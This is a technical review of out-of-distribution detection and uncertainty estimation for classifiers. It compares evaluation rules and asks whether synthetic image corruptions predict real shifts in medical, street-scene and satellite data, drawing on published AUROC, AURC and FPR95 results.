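One of the 2022 tests used a network trained on MNIST digits. In the ordinary version, the detector only had to accept other MNIST digits as in-distribution. In the full-spectrum version, it also had to accept digits from house numbers and postal mail. The OOD images were letters and clothing in both versions. The energy score in the table combines all the logits into one number, and SEM is the researchers' own method.

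| AUROC | Letters, ordinary | Letters, full-spectrum | Clothing, ordinary | Clothing, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 88.8% | 32.5% | 99.4% | 39.7% |
| Energy | 99.7% | 25.5% | 99.9% | 37.6% |
| SEM | 99.5% | 96.7% | 95.0% | 80.2% |

Two detectors that had looked good or nearly perfect fell far below chance. The mix of images makes the drop look larger, because 35,330 of the 45,330 digits that should have been accepted came from the new sources, and an AUROC against a mixed group is the average of the AUROCs against its parts, weighted by their size. If the same network produced both softmax results for letters, a letter scored higher than a house-number or postal digit only about 17% of the time, and the full-spectrum AUROC would have been about 53% with equal numbers of old and new digits.

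Yang and colleagues also built a score from style alone, using only the mean and standard deviation of each feature map in the network's first layer. Such a score contains little information about what an image shows, yet in the ordinary test it had an AUROC of 99.8% for letters and 99.9% for clothing. A detector could therefore pass that test without recognising a single digit. SEM subtracts this style component from a score based on the network's final features:

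$$\text{SEM} = \ln p(\text{final features}) - \ln p(\text{style})$$

The subtraction exactly removes style only if style and content are independent, which is a strong assumption. SEM also benefited from extra training on blended images.

The fall is smaller on ImageNet but still large. Zhang and colleagues added 10,000 corrupted photographs from ImageNet-C, artistic renderings of familiar classes, and newly collected photographs to the images that the detector must accept. With the largest softmax probability as the score, the AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% for near-OOD images and from 85.2% to 72.3% for far-OOD ones. Most of the methods tested lost more than 10 points on near-OOD images. A method that first sorts the classes into groups lost the least, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%. Because the study pooled the three kinds of added image, these figures don't show how much of the loss came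 from blur and noise.

In practice, fog or a dirty lens would affect new classes as well as familiar ones. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) applied the same changing conditions to both, and the AUROC of existing detectors that rely on information about the training distribution dropped to around 0.5.

The new-class rule also has unclear cases. A classifier trained on dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky point out that a cat could then be either a new class or an animal with an unfamiliar appearance. Heavy corruption is also a problem, because under this rule a detector should accept a picture of a dog even if it is too corrupted for anyone to find the dog.

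### Rejecting only the errors

Guérin and colleagues argue that the real purpose of a monitor is to stop wrong predictions, and that OOD detection is only a proxy for this. They call their alternative out-of-model-scope detection. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) take much the same position in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* and call the task failure detection. The label is 1 if the model misclassifies the input and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to choose how much blur makes an input OOD.

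Given 1,000 original images and 1,000 at brightness factor 2, a perfect detector under the any-change rule would reject exactly the brightened ones. It would catch 196 errors but also reject 804 correct predictions, and it would miss the 63 errors on the originals. At factor 4, it would catch 621 errors and reject 379 correct predictions. Detecting a corruption is therefore a reasonable way to catch errors only when the corruption is severe enough to cause many of them.

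Two other papers adopt the error rule. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) does so because the rule avoids the ambiguous definition of OOD, and notes that even training sets contain images that the classifier gets wrong. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) proposes keeping the examples on which the model's prediction matches what people expect and rejecting the others.

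Jaeger and colleagues warn against using AUROC alone here, because the classifier determines which images count as errors. A method that damages the classifier could add errors that are easy to detect and so raise its own AUROC. They recommend the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which is calculated by accepting predictions one at a time, from most to least confident, and averaging the error rate among the accepted predictions over all the steps. For four predictions that are right, right, wrong and right in that order, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the average is about 0.15. Lower is better, and a classifier can lower its AURC by making fewer errors or by being less confident in those it makes.

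The error rule also has drawbacks. The same blurred image can be acceptable for one network but not for another, so the test labels change whenever someone retrains the classifier. The rule also counts lucky guesses as successes. On images with no usable detail, a ten-class network guessing at random would still be right 10% of the time, and under the rule, the detector should accept those guesses.

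### Do detectors react more to appearance or to new classes?

Two studies tried to separate the effects of covariate and semantic shift, and their results seem to conflict.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky wanted new classes without a change in appearance, so they took 31,807 images of 637 classes from the larger collection that ImageNet comes from and checked by hand that the classes were new. They used a separate network to match these images with artistic renderings of familiar classes by visual distance from the training classes. At equal distance, three newer detectors (Energy, ViM and ReAct) reacted more strongly to the renderings than to the new classes.

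One photograph of an ostrich illustrates the problem. Softmax confidence and the three newer detectors (Energy, ViM and ReAct) all initially rated it as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images. After the researchers zoomed the picture, the classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence, higher than for 95.3% of the new-class images. But Energy now rated the ostrich as more familiar than only 83.7% of them, ViM 61.6% and ReAct 61.4%. The picture was chosen as an illustration, but the matched comparison shows the same pattern.

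The researchers also ran detectors on networks with random weights. No data is familiar to an untrained network, so the AUROC should be about 0.5, and it was for new classes. However, the detectors flagged strongly blurred images as OOD and rated strongly noisy ones as more familiar than clean photographs, the opposite of the mistake density models make. A likely reason is that noise makes a random network's outputs larger and blur makes them smaller, and many detectors score inputs with larger outputs as more familiar. Part of a detector's response to corruption may therefore not depend on what the network has learned.

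Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare the question to the sorites paradox, which asks how many grains one can take from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. They measured each image's semantic shift (in content) and covariate shift (in style) instead of drawing a line. They used CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same way, and trained a transformation on short texts to split each representation into content and style parts. Each shift was the distance from the image to its nearest ImageNet neighbour in the corresponding part. They divided each shift into eight levels, which made a grid of 64 groups.

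For most of the eight detectors, the AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the lowest to the highest level of semantic shift. Covariate shift had much less effect, and slightly reduced the AUROC for most detectors. For the detector that uses the largest softmax probability, for example, each step in semantic shift raised the AUROC by about 5.6 points, and each step in covariate shift lowered it by about 2.

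The conflict is smaller than it looks. Long and colleagues counted every image in the grid as OOD, so their figures don't measure how often a detector would wrongly flag a familiar class in a new style. Their photographs also resembled ImageNet's in style. When they used generated images with a wider range of styles, such as papercuts, many detectors flagged images more readily as the style became more extreme. A change of style may therefore obscure an image's content when it is mild, but cause detectors to flag the image when it is strong.

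### Where predictive entropy and mutual information fit in

These findings come mostly from scores other than PE and MI:

| Study | Scores tested | PE or MI? |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | softmax, ODIN, Mahalanobis, their own | neither |
| Yang and colleagues (full-spectrum) | softmax, ODIN, energy, Mahalanobis, SEM | neither |
| Zhang and colleagues | nearly 40 methods | neither |
| Guérin and colleagues | six, including softmax and energy | neither |
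| Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky | nine, including softmax and energy | neither |
| Long and colleagues | eight, including softmax and ODIN | neither |
| Jaeger and colleagues | softmax, dropout scores and others | both |

PE usually behaves much like the largest softmax probability, so the softmax results are a rough guide to it. We can infer little about MI from them, because MI measures disagreement between models and the softmax results come from single networks.

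Jaeger and colleagues computed both scores from 50 dropout passes and tested them under the error rule on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity. These are the results for a convolutional network, as AURC multiplied by 1,000:

| Score (lower is better) | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability, no dropout passes | 93.0 | 289 |
| Largest averaged probability, dropout | 81.4 | 269 |
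| PE, dropout | 81.3 | 273 |
| Expected entropy, dropout | 80.6 | 274 |
| MI, dropout | 88.2 | 282 |

MI was the worst of the four dropout scores on both datasets. All four rank the same predictions, so their results differ only because they order those predictions differently. This fits the earlier argument that total uncertainty is the better guide to errors. PE had no clear advantage over the largest averaged probability, which is simpler to compute. With a vision transformer on corrupted CIFAR-10, a single network's softmax probability scored 9.8, far better than the dropout scores, which ranged from 17.7 to 18.9.

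### Matching the rule to the job

An engineer monitoring a satellite for a failing camera should use the any-change rule. Slight blur matters even if the classifier still labels every forest correctly, because the fault may get worse. A research team that wants a classifier to work in haze, or wants to collect examples of new land-cover types, should use the new-class rule, because a detector that keeps flagging haze would make the new types hard to find. If a person checks the images the system rejects, the error rule fits best, because checking images the classifier got right wastes that person's time.

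One system may need several monitors. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, consider software that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft lands. They propose separate monitors for conditions the system was not designed for, inputs that fall within its design conditions but are unlike the training data, and signs that the model is failing. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) likewise recommends identifying the kind of shift, because different kinds call for different responses.

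A designer who uses a single score has to compromise. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) finds that the best strategy must trade off catching misclassified inputs against separating ID from OOD inputs. Moving the threshold doesn't always help. With the scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.5 from the opening example, any threshold low enough to catch the new classes also flags every blurred image. Separating the new classes from the blurred images would take a second measurement, such as a simple test of sharpness.

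## Do results on synthetic corruptions carry over to changed conditions in the real world?

Real covariate shift can come from a new sensor, another hospital, different patients, bad weather or an unfamiliar region. Such data are slow to collect, which is one reason researchers blur or add noise to images they already have. Whether their results carry over depends on the result in question. Accuracy might fall by about as much in real fog as in artificial fog. The method that performs best in one might also perform best in the other. A score that separates clean images from blurred ones might also separate an old camera's images from a new camera's, and a threshold that flags most blurred images might flag most of the new camera's.

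Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the rest. Suppose the scores of clean satellite images are normally distributed, and the threshold flags 5% of them. Blurred images and images from a new camera have the same spread of scores but higher means. With detector A, the mean is 3 standard deviations higher for blurred images and 1 higher for images from the new camera. With detector B, the increases are 2.5 and 0.5.

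| | AUROC, blur | Blurred images caught | AUROC, new camera | New camera's images caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.98 | 91% | 0.76 | 26% |
| Detector B | 0.96 | 80% | 0.64 | 13% |

A is better on both the blurred images and the new camera's images, so the ranking carries over, but the separation does not. The threshold that caught nine in ten blurred images catches about a quarter of the new camera's. Several studies instead measure whether high scores identify wrong answers under the new conditions.

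### Artificial and real bad weather

The most favourable evidence comes from street scenes. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as road or car to every pixel. They took models trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and tested them on Cityscapes images with the 15 standard corruptions at severity 3 and on ACDC, which has similar scenes in real fog, rain and snow and at night. They measured performance by mean intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions of a class divided by the area covered by either, averaged over the classes.

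Across models, average performance on the 15 corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with performance on ACDC. The correlations for individual conditions varied widely:

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The weak result for night is unsurprising, because the brightness corruption makes images lighter. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, but the standard artificial fog doesn't account for distance. Artificial snow did best even though it looks different from real snow to people, and artificial frost tracked real fog better than artificial fog did. So a corruption's name and appearance don't reliably show which real condition it can stand in for.

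The correlations Agnihotri and colleagues report can show that the ranking of models roughly carries over to real conditions, but not how much performance the models lose, because a correlation stays the same if every model loses another 20 points in real fog. This is a narrower claim than their conclusion that researchers need not photograph real bad weather. The study also used a single severity and measured segmentation performance, not predictive entropy (PE) or mutual information (MI). *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same group, covers 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors. It repeats the claim that corruptions can stand in for real shifts, but it also measures performance.

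### Better models or more robust ones?

An older study of photographs found hardly any such link once it took ordinary accuracy into account. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet classifiers. A model that does well on standard images usually does well on altered ones too, so raw accuracy after a shift mixes general quality with robustness. To separate the two, the researchers fitted a curve $\beta$ to 78 ordinarily trained models, which predicts accuracy on the shifted images from accuracy on the standard ones. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats the prediction:

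$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}})$$

If models with 80% accuracy on the standard images normally get 70% on the shifted ones, one that gets 73% has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

One natural shift was ImageNetV2, a new test set whose makers repeated the original ImageNet collection procedure. Models' accuracy on the original test set predicted their accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Among models with some special training, effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Brightness changes and Gaussian blur were better predictors than most other corruptions. But models trained on brightness changes or blur were not substantially more robust on newly collected photographs, so the link doesn't seem to be causal.

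The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw performance. If performance under corruption ($S$) and under real shift ($R$) are related only through performance on clean images ($C$), then

$$r_{SR} = r_{SC} \times r_{CR}$$

If results on synthetic corruptions and on real shifts had correlations of 0.90 and 0.85 with clean performance, they would correlate with each other at 0.765 even without any shared robustness. That is about the correlation found for the street scenes. The 0.90 and 0.85 are made-up values, and the true ones may be lower. The real shifts also differ, since ACDC contains the kind of weather that some of the corruptions imitate, while ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs.

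Results also vary among natural shifts. Taori and colleagues found that a model trained with two methods of distorting images had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renderings of familiar classes. Artificial changes can therefore prepare a network for some real ones. Far more training data was the main thing that helped on ImageNetV2, but it only reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points in the best case.

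The street-scene result is useful for choosing among existing models for foggy roads, because that choice depends on raw performance. The photograph study is more relevant to whether a technique that helps against noise will also help with a new camera. Neither study tested uncertainty.

### Patients who differ from the training data

Ulmer and colleagues tested this on intensive care records from two databases. MIMIC-III comes from one hospital in Boston, and eICU from many hospitals across the United States. Most of their networks predicted deaths in hospital with an AUROC of about 0.85 on each database.

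Their artificial test multiplied one feature by up to 10,000. The AUROC of a useful score should have risen with the factor, but for most methods it fell to well below 0.5, whether the score was PE, MI or the largest softmax probability. The networks' predictions were more confident for corrupted records than for real ones, as one would expect if the members saturate and all predict the same class. The exceptions were variational inference and an "anchored" ensemble, which ties each member's weights to a different random point and so seems to keep the members diverse.

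For a more realistic test, Ulmer and colleagues removed whole groups of patients from the training data and used them as OOD inputs. The groups were defined by age, sex, ethnicity, diagnosis or type of admission. Newborns were the only group that any method detected, even though many features differed significantly between the other groups and the remaining patients.

A statistically significant difference between groups can be far too small to identify individuals. With 1,000 patients in each of two groups, a difference of 0.12 standard deviations in a feature's mean is significant at the 1% level that the researchers used, but the feature's AUROC is only 0.53. Multiplying a heart rate by 1,000 is a much larger change, yet most scores failed on both tests.

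When the networks had not trained on emergency admissions, uncertainty was barely better than chance at identifying these patients, and the AUROC for predicting death was only 0.71 to 0.74. Doctors would have received worse predictions for these patients without any warning.

Swapping the two databases gave the opposite combination. Their records barely overlapped when plotted together, yet the networks predicted deaths about equally well on both. Variational inference and the anchored ensemble, the two methods that had stood out in the artificial test, detected the change comparatively well when the networks were trained on the Boston data, but not in the reverse direction. Choosing variational inference on that basis would be rash. Its AUROC for predicting death was only 0.61 to 0.63, and Ulmer and colleagues suspect that its members disagreed because they had underfitted the data.

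Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, returned to newborns, the one group that had stood out. They trained a newer kind of variational network on MIMIC-III intensive-care patients and tested it on newborns. MI had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.69 for the largest softmax probability. With a deep ensemble, MI reached 0.75. Newborns differ from adult patients about as much as any patient group can, so this result is little evidence of how well MI detects subtler changes.

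### Retinal photographs from another country

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 35,126 photographs from the United States to recognise cases that threaten sight. They then tested them on 2,929 photographs from India, where the patients and cameras were different and the images were noisier. They used predictive entropy to choose which photographs to refer to a doctor, starting with the most uncertain.

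The three-member deep ensemble detected disease with an AUROC of 90.3% on American photographs and 94.2% on Indian ones. Referring the most uncertain 70% of the American photographs raised its AUROC on the rest to 95.0%, but doing the same with the Indian photographs lowered it to 67.4%.

Readers can also use the published accuracies to calculate each method's error rate at different levels of certainty. If a method is right on 87.5% of all answers and 92.4% of the more certain half, it must be wrong on about 17% of the less certain half.

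| Error rate | Least certain 50% | Next 20% | Most certain 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, US | 17% | 4% | 2% |
| Deep ensemble, India | 17% | 4% | 10% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, US | 16% | 4% | 2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, India | 15% | 12% | 12% |
| Variational ensemble, US | 20% | 7% | 3% |
| Variational ensemble, India | 20% | 7% | 6% |

The change of country from the US to India led the deep ensemble to make more errors among its most certain answers, which no doctor would check. Dropout's uncertainty was nearly useless in India. An ensemble of variational networks had been the least accurate of the three in the US, but in India its uncertainty still roughly ranked its answers by how likely they were to be wrong.

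Band and colleagues conclude that, for most methods, using predictive entropy to refer patients was no better than referring them at random, which seems too harsh on the deep ensemble. Referring the most uncertain half of patients raised its accuracy from 87.5% to 92.4%, whereas random referral would have left it unchanged. But they are right that a good diagnostic AUROC didn't reveal the problem, and that the method with the best uncertainty estimates in one country was among the worst in the other. If the ranking of methods can change this much between two sets of real photographs, a ranking on blurred photographs is weak evidence about either set.

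The same benchmark contains a real shift that did not cause this problem. Band and colleagues trained networks on photographs showing at most moderate disease and tested them on severe cases. Accuracy rose steadily as more patients were referred to a doctor, and with dropout it reached 100% once about half were referred. Severe disease often looks like a stronger version of moderate disease, so the networks had already learned many of the relevant signs.

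### Which class do the members disagree about?

In medicine, disagreement between two harmless diagnoses matters less than disagreement about a dangerous one. MI combines both in one number, so Toure and Stephens split it by class. If $\bar p_k$ is the members' average probability for class $k$ and $\text{Var}[p_k]$ is the variance of their probabilities, the share of that class is

$$C_k = \frac{\text{Var}[p_k]}{2\,\bar p_k}$$

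The shares add up to approximately MI. If two members give a dangerous condition probabilities of 0.02 and 0.10, the mean is 0.06 and the variance is 0.0016, so the dangerous class has a share of 0.0133. The harmless alternative has the same variance but a mean of 0.94, so its share is only 0.0009. The two shares sum to 0.0142, compared with an exact MI of 0.0154. Dividing by the mean keeps a rare class from having a negligible share just because its probabilities are small.

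Toure and Stephens tested variational networks on 39,970 retinal photographs, referring the 20% of cases with the highest scores. Among the serious cases it did not refer, the system wrongly called 40% safe when the score was predictive entropy, 34% when it was mutual information, and 30% when it was the larger of the two serious grades' shares. Toure and Stephens pooled photographs from three sources, including the American and Indian collections that Band and colleagues had kept apart, and then split them by patient, so this did not test performance under shift.

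Even so, the advantage depended on the source of the members, and with dropout the serious-class share was barely better than MI over the whole range of referral rates. On the newborns, most of the rise in disagreement concerned the survival class, whose average share was 2.15 times as high as for ordinary patients. The death class's average share was 1.30 times as high. The death share alone had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.82 for both shares together. A score tuned to the dangerous class can therefore be good for choosing referrals but worse at detecting unfamiliar patients than a score that uses both classes.

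### Pathology slides and weather

Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2020 digital pathology study by Thagaard and colleagues to support their call for more careful use of uncertainty in medicine. *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) reports more encouraging results for models trained on one cohort of CAMELYON, a collection of lymph-node slides, and tested on another. An ensemble's PE still helped to identify slides that the models got wrong, while uncertainty from a single model was less dependable. The experiment also applied a rejection threshold chosen on validation data, which is closer to real use than an AUROC. However, it measured whether PE finds errors, not whether it recognises slides from a new cohort.

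*Shifts* (2021) collects data with real shifts outside medicine, from industrial services for weather prediction, machine translation and vehicle motion prediction. *Shifts 2.0* (2022) extends the collection. Models for these tasks output numbers, sentences or paths instead of a single class, so the usual PE and MI don't apply directly.

When models predict temperatures, variances can replace PE and MI. The total variance of an ensemble's prediction is the average of the members' own variances plus the variance of their means, just as PE is expected entropy plus MI. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (Lakara, Seth and colleagues, 2021) compared these variances as uncertainty scores on the weather data from *Shifts*, using ensembles of ten decision-tree models. Its measure summarises how much error remains as the system withholds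 its most uncertain predictions, so lower is better. Total variance and the variance of the means, the counterparts of PE and MI, were almost equally useful, at 1.27 and 1.29. The average of the members' own variances scored 1.42. A single model scored 1.89, though part of the ensemble's advantage may come from better temperature predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates.

### Satellite images from other sources

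The satellite study by Anumasa and colleagues connects synthetic and real changes more directly, because the researchers used blur for training and other datasets for testing. Besides UCM, where rewarding the output heads for disagreeing on blurred images had improved the AUROC of MI, they tested the heads on AID, another set of aerial photographs, and on the near and far sets from their worldwide collection. These are MI's results for the type of network that benefited most, where the last two columns give the FPR95, here the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted:

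| Unfamiliar images | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, blur training | Accepted, ordinary training | Accepted, blur training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AID | 94.4% | 96.5% | 28.4% | 20.5% |
| Worldwide, near | 90.5% | 92.5% | 40.3% | 36.9% |
| Worldwide, far | 92.0% | 94.5% | 44.6% | 30.7% |

So training the heads to disagree about blur also made their disagreement more useful for detecting images unlike their training data. With the second type of network, the AUROC rose by less than a point on all three sets, but the share of near images accepted by mistake also rose, from 36.0% to 39.5%.

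PE's slight estimated lead over MI on blurred and noisy images also appeared on UCM and AID. The same ensemble of five ordinary networks had an AUROC of 95.5% with PE and 95.2% with MI on UCM, and 96.2% with PE and 95.6% with MI on AID. These gaps are small, and checking whether the pattern is general would require PE results for the worldwide sets.

It's harder to tell what the detectors responded to. Anumasa and colleagues didn't separate out the classes that UCM and AID share with EuroSAT, so the camera, the places and the classes all changed together. The near set comes closest to a pure change of region, because its images also come from Sentinel-2 satellites and its classes overlap in meaning with EuroSAT's. The AUROC of 92.5% on that set is good if the goal is to flag any change, but worrying if the classifier is meant to work in new countries. The researchers also resized every image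 to 64 × 64 pixels, which can change how much ground a pixel covers, so some of the separation may come from the resizing.

The ranking of methods can change between datasets even when the corruption stays the same. In *Uncertainty evaluation of segmentation models for Earth observation*, Rey, Mnih and colleagues (2025) added patches of Gaussian noise to two sets of satellite images and used uncertainty to find the noisy pixels. Ensembles generally did best on images of French farmland, but on a worldwide set of images of forests and other land cover they came third, behind single networks and networks with a random layer before the output.

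Entropy was better than the largest probability for finding noisy pixels, but the largest probability was better for finding the network's mistakes on clean images. No score worked well unless the noise was much stronger in testing than in training, so a network trained on images from an ageing, noisy sensor may give little warning as the sensor slowly gets worse.

### Why added noise can be a poor stand-in

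Added noise is independent from pixel to pixel, whereas haze or a new sensor usually changes neighbouring pixels together. This affects a network in a different way even if each pixel changes by the same amount. Suppose a unit computes the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i x_i$ over a patch of pixels. Independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ changes the sum by a random amount with standard deviation

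$$\sigma \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If a new sensor instead makes every pixel brighter by $\sigma$, the sum changes by $\sigma \sum_i w_i$. For $\sigma = 0.1$, two simple units respond as follows:

| Unit | Typical change from noise | Change from a brighter sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 25 pixels | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| One pixel minus its neighbour | 0.14 | 0 |

The averaging unit responds five times as strongly to the brighter sensor as to the noise, while the edge-detecting unit responds only to the noise. A network that relies on edges could therefore become very uncertain about noisy images but remain confident about images from a brighter sensor. Blur changes neighbouring pixels together, but only by removing fine detail, whereas a sharper new camera would add it.

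In the real world, several conditions can also change at once. The move from American to Indian photographs changed the patients, the cameras and the amount of noise. Adding noise to American photographs would have kept the same patients and diagnoses, so it could not have produced confident mistakes about kinds of patients that the American data lacked. Preprocessing further complicates the comparison. Band and colleagues applied Gaussian smoothing to every photograph before training and testing, so mild blur might not have been out of distribution for their networks.

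Many small changes can add up to a large one even when no single feature looks unusual. If a new group of patients differs from the original group by 0.3 standard deviations in one feature, that feature alone separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.58. With 25 independent features that each differ this much, the best possible combination has an AUROC of 0.86. But a classifier's uncertainty may not track that combination, because the network has learned to weigh features by how well they predict the label, not by how typical their values are. The artificial test on medical records made one feature extreme and left the other 587 unchanged, so it didn't test for this kind of change.

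Finally, many real changes are mild, and uncertainty is worst at detecting mild corruptions. A good classifier loses less than ten points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, far less than it loses under strong noise. Real changes also have no severity number. Even if an experimenter knows that a detector's AUROC rises from 0.55 to 0.95 as blur increases, they still have to guess which point on that curve, if any, corresponds to a new camera.

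## Can label uncertainty reveal an input of an entirely new kind?

Label uncertainty can often reveal a new kind of input, but it isn't guaranteed to. Noise and blur only change how familiar classes look, so a corrupted test set contains no semantic shift. A glacier image from the usual satellite may be sharp, well lit and free of noise, but still be new to a land-cover classifier that has no glacier class. Predictive entropy (PE) and mutual information (MI) can flag such an image only if the networks' predictions are spread across several known classes or differ from one another.

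### Fitting a label and recognising a stranger

Li and colleagues argue that label uncertainty is therefore the wrong thing to measure. The network that separates cats from dogs can mislabel an airplane because it never had to learn how airplanes differ from either animal. They also trained a small network to tell automobiles from trucks and then showed it dogs. It labelled dogs as trucks with the same range of confidence as it had for real trucks, so any threshold that accepts the trucks also accepts those dogs.

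By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input $x$ is out-of-distribution (OOD) are

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{P(\text{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})} \times \frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{ID})}$$

A classifier trained only on in-distribution (ID) data estimates the probability of each label, assuming the input is familiar. It doesn't estimate any of the terms above. The numerator of the first fraction also depends on which unfamiliar inputs will appear, and nobody knows that in advance.

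This shows that label uncertainty and unfamiliarity are different quantities. They could still rise and fall together, and experiments are needed to measure how closely.

### Confident mistakes on ImageNet

Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet. The unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-OOD (the hand-checked set of new classes), Textures (photographs of surfaces) and iNaturalist (plants and animals). They used four scores computed from one network's logits, including entropy, which is PE with a single member. The FPR95, here the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted, averaged more than 60% for every score.

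These are the entropy results for three of the networks. ResNet-50 is a standard convolutional network, and the other two are large transformers pretrained on far more images.

| Unfamiliar images accepted | ImageNet-OOD | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.0% | 52.2% |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP pretraining | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| ViT-G/14, DINOv2 pretraining | 45.0% | 33.2% |

Results vary widely around the overall average. Across all 14 networks, entropy wrongly accepts about 47% of the textures. Pretraining also helps a lot, but even the best network in the table accepts nearly half of the new classes.

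Striped surfaces were especially hard to detect as out-of-distribution. All the scores performed close to chance on them, and ResNet-50 classified many of them with very high confidence. This may be because stripes are strong evidence for a known class, such as zebra.

The opposite failure occurs with familiar photographs that show several objects. Li and colleagues used human annotations to pick out ImageNet images with more than one valid label. The networks were much less certain about these than about other familiar images, and the AUROC for separating them from new classes was only about 0.6. Blended digits cause the same problem for PE. The test used single networks, so it doesn't show how well an ensemble's MI would have done.

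The language experiment is weaker evidence. A model that judges whether one sentence follows from another was 96.3% accurate on its own data. A test based on entropy accepted 95.7% of sentence pairs from another collection, SNLI, which is no better than an uninformative score would do. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so this is mainly covariate shift, and high confidence is appropriate when the model still answers correctly.

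Some bad results also come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one near-OOD detection benchmark had included a class from the training data in its OOD set. Correcting the mistake raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper still agrees with Li and colleagues that a wide gap remains between ordinary detectors and one that has seen the OOD data.

### Does MI vanish with enough data?

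Li and colleagues also reject MI, although it seems to escape part of this criticism by leaving out ambiguity that the members agree on. They argue that as the ID training set grows without limit, the posterior contracts around a single setting of the weights. Samples from it then agree on every input, so MI falls to 0 everywhere. A low MI therefore doesn't show that an input is familiar, since even a glacier image would have an MI of 0 while the classifier still had no glacier class.

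To illustrate this, they took the features of a network trained on ImageNet and trained a new last layer to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. They used a Laplace approximation to get the posterior over that layer's weights. As they added training data, the posterior contracted and detection got worse, until it was about as good as detection with a single fixed setting of the weights.

However, the experiment plots the largest softmax probability rather than mutual information. Like predictive entropy, that probability reflects total uncertainty. When the ensemble members disagree less, the uncertainty of a single network remains, so one would expect a similar result for predictive entropy. Mutual information could behave differently even when disagreement is small, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

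Linear regression shows why. With $n$ training examples and a weak prior, the variance of the members' predictions for an input with features $x$ is approximately

$$v(x) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\, x^\top S^{-1} x$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the training targets and $S$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the training data. A hundred times as much data makes every variance a hundred times smaller. If the members' predictions for a glacier vary four times as much as for a forest, they still do so afterwards, and the AUROC is unchanged. The order disappears only in the limit, when every score is exactly 0. A fixed threshold would fail much sooner.

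Classification adds a weakness that has nothing to do with the amount of data. With two classes and small disagreements,

$$\text{MI} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar p\,(1 - \bar p)\, v$$

where $\bar p$ is the average probability of one class and $v$ is the variance of the difference between the two logits. The factor $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ is 0.25 for an ambiguous dog at 50–50, but only 0.0099 for an airplane that the members label "dog" with 99% probability. The airplane's logits would have to vary 25 times as much to give the same MI. So MI can miss confident mistakes for much the same reason as PE does.

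### Weights that stay free

The contraction argument also assumes that the data eventually constrain every weight. The dead pixels in MNIST are a counterexample, because their weights keep their prior distribution however many digits the network trains on. In a linear regression with independent features, a prior standard deviation of 1 and noise of the same size, the standard deviation of a weight after $n$ examples is $1/\sqrt{1 + n s^2}$, where $s$ measures how much its feature varies in training:

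| Variation of the feature, $s$ | 100 examples | 10,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An input that differs from the training data along the last feature will always make the members disagree. Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026) take a similar view in *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning*. They prove that MI vanishes as data accumulate if the model can represent the true process and its parameters converge to the correct values. In a remark outside the theorem, they add that MI can stay large for OOD inputs, where the training data don't constrain the predictions. However, if the correct parameter values fix the prediction for every input, MI vanishes on OOD inputs too.

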